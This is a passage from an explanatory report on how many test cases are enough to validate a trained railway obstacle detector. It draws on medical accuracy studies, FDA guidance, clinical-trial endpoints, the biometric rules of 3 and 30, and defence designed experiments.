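For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 5 percentage points, this gives 139 people with the disease. The same formula gives 139 people without the disease if the researchers expect a specificity of 90%. Suppose that 2% of the patients who come to the clinic have the disease, and that the researchers enrol patients as they arrive:

| What the study has to estimate | People needed | Patients to enrol |
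|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, to within 5 points | 139 with the disease | 6,950 |
| Specificity, to within 5 points | 139 without the disease | 142 |
| Specificity, to within 1 point | 3,458 without the disease | 3,529 |

Because the disease is rare, the total number of patients depends on how many are needed to find enough sick people. Even if the researchers want to know specificity five times more precisely, finding enough sick people still requires nearly twice as many patients as measuring specificity does. A sample of 6,950 patients would include 139 people with the disease on average, but to have a 95% chance of finding at least that many, the researchers need about 8,000.

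A study with these numbers gives a precise estimate, but the test may still fail to meet a required standard. Suppose the study has to show, at the usual 95% confidence, that the test's sensitivity is above 85%. With 139 sick people, a test with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass less than half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the study needs about 363 sick people, which means about 18,000 patients in total.

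A cheaper study could recruit 139 hospital patients known to have the disease and 139 healthy volunteers. But people already in hospital tend to be more seriously ill, and their disease is often easier to detect, so the measured sensitivity may be too high. The railway's test could be biased in the same way. Real obstacles are rare, so staff have to stage them, and may well put them where they are easy to see.

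Researchers also need a reliable way to establish who has the disease, such as a biopsy. If they check mainly the patients with positive results, they will seriously overestimate the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects. Suppose 100 patients are ill and the test detects 80 of them. If doctors take a biopsy from everyone with a positive result but from only 1 in 10 of the others, they will find about 2 of the 20 missed patients. The test will seem to have detected 80 of 82 ill patients, a sensitivity of 98% instead of 80%. A railway that investigates every emergency stop but never watches recordings of uneventful journeys would overestimate its detector's sensitivity in the same way.

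An estimate precise enough for a clinic would not be precise enough for the railway, because a test with 90% sensitivity misses 1 case in 10. Doctors can accept that if they also examine the patient, order other tests and ask the patient to return. Whether they should depends on how much harm a missed case does and how well the existing test performs, so the formula can't determine d.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

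FDA reviewers judge a maker's case that its testing is sufficient before a device goes on sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks for test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It also asks makers to report the uncertainty of their results and analyse performance in relevant groups of patients. It does not prescribe one sample size for all such devices.

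Reporting results for separate groups requires many more patients. If 42 of the 139 sick people in the example are over 75, the study measures sensitivity in that group only to within about 9 points. Measuring it to within 5 points takes 139 sick people from that group alone.

Independent data from another hospital can reveal errors that a larger sample from the same hospital would not. Adelard gives the example of a program that is meant to detect anomalies in X-ray images but instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. If the test images come from the same hospitals, the program will do well on them too.

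The FDA has a procedure for handling retraining, which the nuclear industry lacks. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes to a model, how the maker will test each new version and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without a new application each time.

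This avoids a review, but each new version must still be tested. The railway and the detector's maker could agree on such a plan, requiring each retrained version to detect 2,995 fresh obstacles without a miss. The plan would also have to limit the number of attempts, or one version might eventually pass by luck.

### What clinical trials add

A diagnostic study shows whether a test detects a disease. A clinical trial can show whether patients are better off for being tested. An accurate test for an untreatable disease may not help anyone. The equivalent for the train is to check both that the detector reports the obstacle and that the train stops in time.

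Researchers choose a clinical trial's main outcome, called the *primary endpoint*, before they see the results. If a drug does nothing and they compare ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. If they could then present that outcome as the purpose of the trial, many useless drugs would seem to work. The maker of a detector could do the same by trying several scoring distances and reporting the one with no misses.

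Checking a clinical trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false finding. If researchers test the results at the 5% level five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, that risk rises from 5% to about 14%. Trial statisticians therefore set stricter limits for early stopping in advance. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the interim results and can recommend stopping if patients are being harmed.

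Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a fatal reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean 1,000 deaths among a million patients. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a product, and can require new warnings or withdraw it.

The railway can adopt the fixed endpoint unchanged. Monitoring will help it less, because its 20 trains meet only 40 dangerous obstacles a year, whereas a drug with a million users soon produces evidence about rare reactions. The railway would have to monitor near misses and disagreements between the camera and radar instead.

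### Biometrics: the rules of 3 and 30

A biometric system compares fingerprints, faces or other features. It makes a *false match* when it accepts samples from two different people as coming from the same person, and a *false non-match* when it fails to match two samples from the same person. Testers count comparisons and expect some errors.

In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, Iyer (2015), a statistician at the American standards institute NIST, explains two rules of thumb for choosing the number of comparisons to test. One is the *rule of 3*, for which Iyer cites articles from the early 1980s, including one in a medical journal. This rule simplifies the zero-failure formula and puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/N, with 95% confidence, after N independent comparisons without an error. Iyer considers the simplification satisfactory for about 30 or more comparisons.

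The *rule of 30* is for measuring an error rate. If a test produces at least 30 errors, the testers can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. The random variation in a count of k rare errors is about √k, so the relative uncertainty at 90% confidence is

1.645 / √k, which is 0.30 when k = 30.

Testers use the rule to plan the size of a test. If they expect an error rate of 1%, they need 3,000 comparisons to get 30 errors on average. At 0.1%, they need 30,000. A more precise estimate requires more errors, and so a larger test. At 95% confidence, Iyer's table gives 103 errors for an uncertainty of 20% and 386 for 10%.

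For a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the rule of 3 requires 3,000 obstacles and the rule of 30 requires 30,000. At 12 approaches a day, the larger test would take almost seven years. It would show that the miss rate is between about 0.7 and 1.3 in 1,000. That precision is useful for comparing detectors, but the railway doesn't need it if it only wants to know whether the rate is below a limit.

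The rule of 30 can mislead a railway that uses it as a condition for acceptance. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 would miss about 3 of the 30,000 obstacles. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but with three misses the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate would still be about 0.26 in 1,000, well within the target.

Iyer warns against testing until 30 errors appear, because testers would not know in advance how large the test would be. For the detector that misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles, reaching 30 errors would take about 300,000 obstacles. Statisticians can analyse such a test correctly, but few railways would agree to pay for it.

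Both rules assume that comparisons are independent, but biometric tests often break this assumption. If 100 people each give one fingerprint, testers can compare every pair of prints, for a total of 4,950 comparisons. If there are no false matches, the rule of 3 seems to support an error rate of at most 0.06%. But one unusual finger affects 99 of those comparisons. If the testers instead divide the people into 50 separate pairs, the comparisons are independent, but the rule supports an error rate of at most 6%. The full 4,950 comparisons provide stronger evidence than the 50, but neither rule can be used to calculate how much stronger. Iyer says the rule of 30 has no mathematical justification when testers reuse the same people.

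This is hard to reconcile with a requirement that Iyer quotes from an earlier edition of the biometrics standard. Testers had to collect enough samples from each person for the total number of attempts to exceed the number the relevant rule requires. A tester could meet that requirement with a few people who each make hundreds of attempts. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), has separate provisions for multiple attempts per person and for test size, and an annex on random uncertainty.

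The acceptable error rate depends on how people will use the system. If a fingerprint system has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a thief who tries one stolen phone has a small chance of unlocking it. If the police search a database of 1,000 people who are not the suspect, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. The buyer therefore has to judge whether the measured error rate is acceptable for the intended use. A buyer who finds false matches too common can often raise the match threshold and accept more false non-matches instead of rejecting the system.

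Face recognition already relies on trained networks, so this practice needs little adaptation. The railway only has to count separate approaches instead of pictures. However, ISO/IEC excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system. Random tests don't measure how easily a determined attacker could find an error, and this limit also applies to a vandal who tries to hide an obstacle from a train.

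### Defence: designed experiments

Military testers often have very few test runs, because each may use up a missile or occupy a ship. They can get more information from each run by measuring a quantity, such as a distance, and by planning which conditions to test together. Statisticians call such a plan a *designed experiment*.

Suppose the railway wants to know how light, rain and obstacle size affect the distance at which the detector first reports an obstacle. With two settings for each factor, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The staff stage four approaches in each, or 32 in total, in random order. They can estimate the effect of rain by comparing the 16 wet approaches with the 16 dry ones, and they can use the same 32 approaches to estimate the effects of light and size.

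If distances under the same conditions vary with a standard deviation of 40 metres, the 95% uncertainty for each effect is

1.96 × 40 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 28 metres.

The staff could instead start with a large obstacle on a dry day and change one factor at a time. They would have four set-ups with eight approaches each, and the uncertainty would rise to about 39 metres. They would need 64 approaches to match the designed experiment.

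Changing one factor at a time can also hide an *interaction*, where the combined effect of two factors differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the detector reports obstacles at 900 metres on dry days, 860 on wet days and 840 at dusk in dry weather. The railway might expect 800 metres at dusk in the rain. A designed experiment includes that combination and might find a distance of only 620 metres, barely more than the train needs to stop.

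Testing is sufficient here when it has a good enough chance of detecting an effect that matters. With 32 approaches, the staff have about an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 40 metres. The experiment is a very good way to find out where to look for misses, but 32 approaches without a miss would support only a claim that the miss rate is at most 9 in 100. The experiment also gives every combination equal weight, so its average doesn't predict performance on a line where rain at dusk is rare.

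Larger experiments save runs by leaving out some combinations of factors and assuming that interactions among three or more factors are small. This assumption often works for physical quantities that change smoothly. It is less safe for a trained network, which may respond abruptly to a particular combination.

### The American guidebook on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test AI during development, concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, the very large number of parameters and a complicated dependence on the training data. Developers also tend to change these systems quickly. All this makes it harder to generalise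 from a particular test to the decision officials have to make.

The guidebook does not apply this argument to AI whose rules people have written by hand. It treats such programs as ordinary software, for which standard methods are enough. For learned systems, its summary emphasises four changes:

- **Testers join early.** Developers refine a model repeatedly, so testers should measure it throughout development.
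- **Formal methods supplement physical tests.** These are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system.
- **Requirements have to be testable in practice.** Testers should check that someone could actually run a test programme for each requirement.
- **Testing informs how people will use the system.** Results on matters such as teamwork between people and machines should influence the plan for its use as well as its design.

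The requirement that tests be practical may be the most useful of these for the railway. "Misses no more than 1 obstacle in a billion" is testable in principle, but no one could stage enough obstacles to test it. A team that notices this before signing the contract can add a second sensor or lower the train's speed, instead of being left with a requirement it can't enforce.

Formal methods look less promising for the detector because the National Academies committee found that they did not scale to large networks. They could still help with the braking program or with a simple monitor that restricts what the learned component can do.

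When testers help developers improve a model early on, they also show them which cases it gets wrong. The railway therefore needs a separate set of obstacles for the final test.

The guidebook describes testing as a continuing "campaign of learning" that informs decisions, rather than a series of separate events. Officials judge whether the evidence justifies the next step. After a poor result, they may ask for changes or restrict the conditions in which soldiers use the system. That flexibility is sensible for equipment that changes every few months, but it makes it easier to keep postponing a clear pass-or-fail decision. A passenger railway should combine continuous testing with a final test against a limit set in advance.

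### How well each practice carries over to a trained model

Avionics belongs in the comparison too, although its software practice relies mainly on written requirements and code coverage instead of measured failure rates.

| Practice | When testing is sufficient | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: statistical testing | The final version passes a set number of random demands without a failure. | Well, for moderate targets | The method doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Realistic inputs and correct answers are harder to obtain for pictures than for reactor signals. |
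| Medicine: accuracy studies | The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are precise enough for the intended use. | Well | Researchers already expect errors and count misses and false alarms separately. Stricter limits require far more cases than most clinics need. |
| Medicine: trials and monitoring | The system meets an endpoint chosen in advance, and users keep reporting harm after approval. | Partly | A fixed endpoint works for any system. Monitoring reveals rare misses slowly in a small fleet, and retraining changes the system that it monitors. |
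| Biometrics: rules of 3 and 30 | Enough independent comparisons produce no errors, or about 30 errors. | Well | Testers already apply them to trained networks. Repeated use of the same people, obstacles or recordings breaks the assumption of independence. |
| Defence: designed experiments | The test has a good chance of detecting an effect that matters. | Partly | They find difficult conditions with few runs, but a network may behave abruptly between the tested conditions, and small experiments can't show that misses are rare. |
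| Defence: testing throughout development | Officials have enough evidence for the next decision. | Partly | It suits models that change often, but developers can learn from the tests, so a final test needs fresh cases. |
| Avionics: requirements and code coverage | Tests check every requirement and exercise the code to the depth that its criticality demands. | Poorly for the network, well for the code around it | Nobody can write down the correct response to every picture, and one picture can exercise nearly all of the network's code. |
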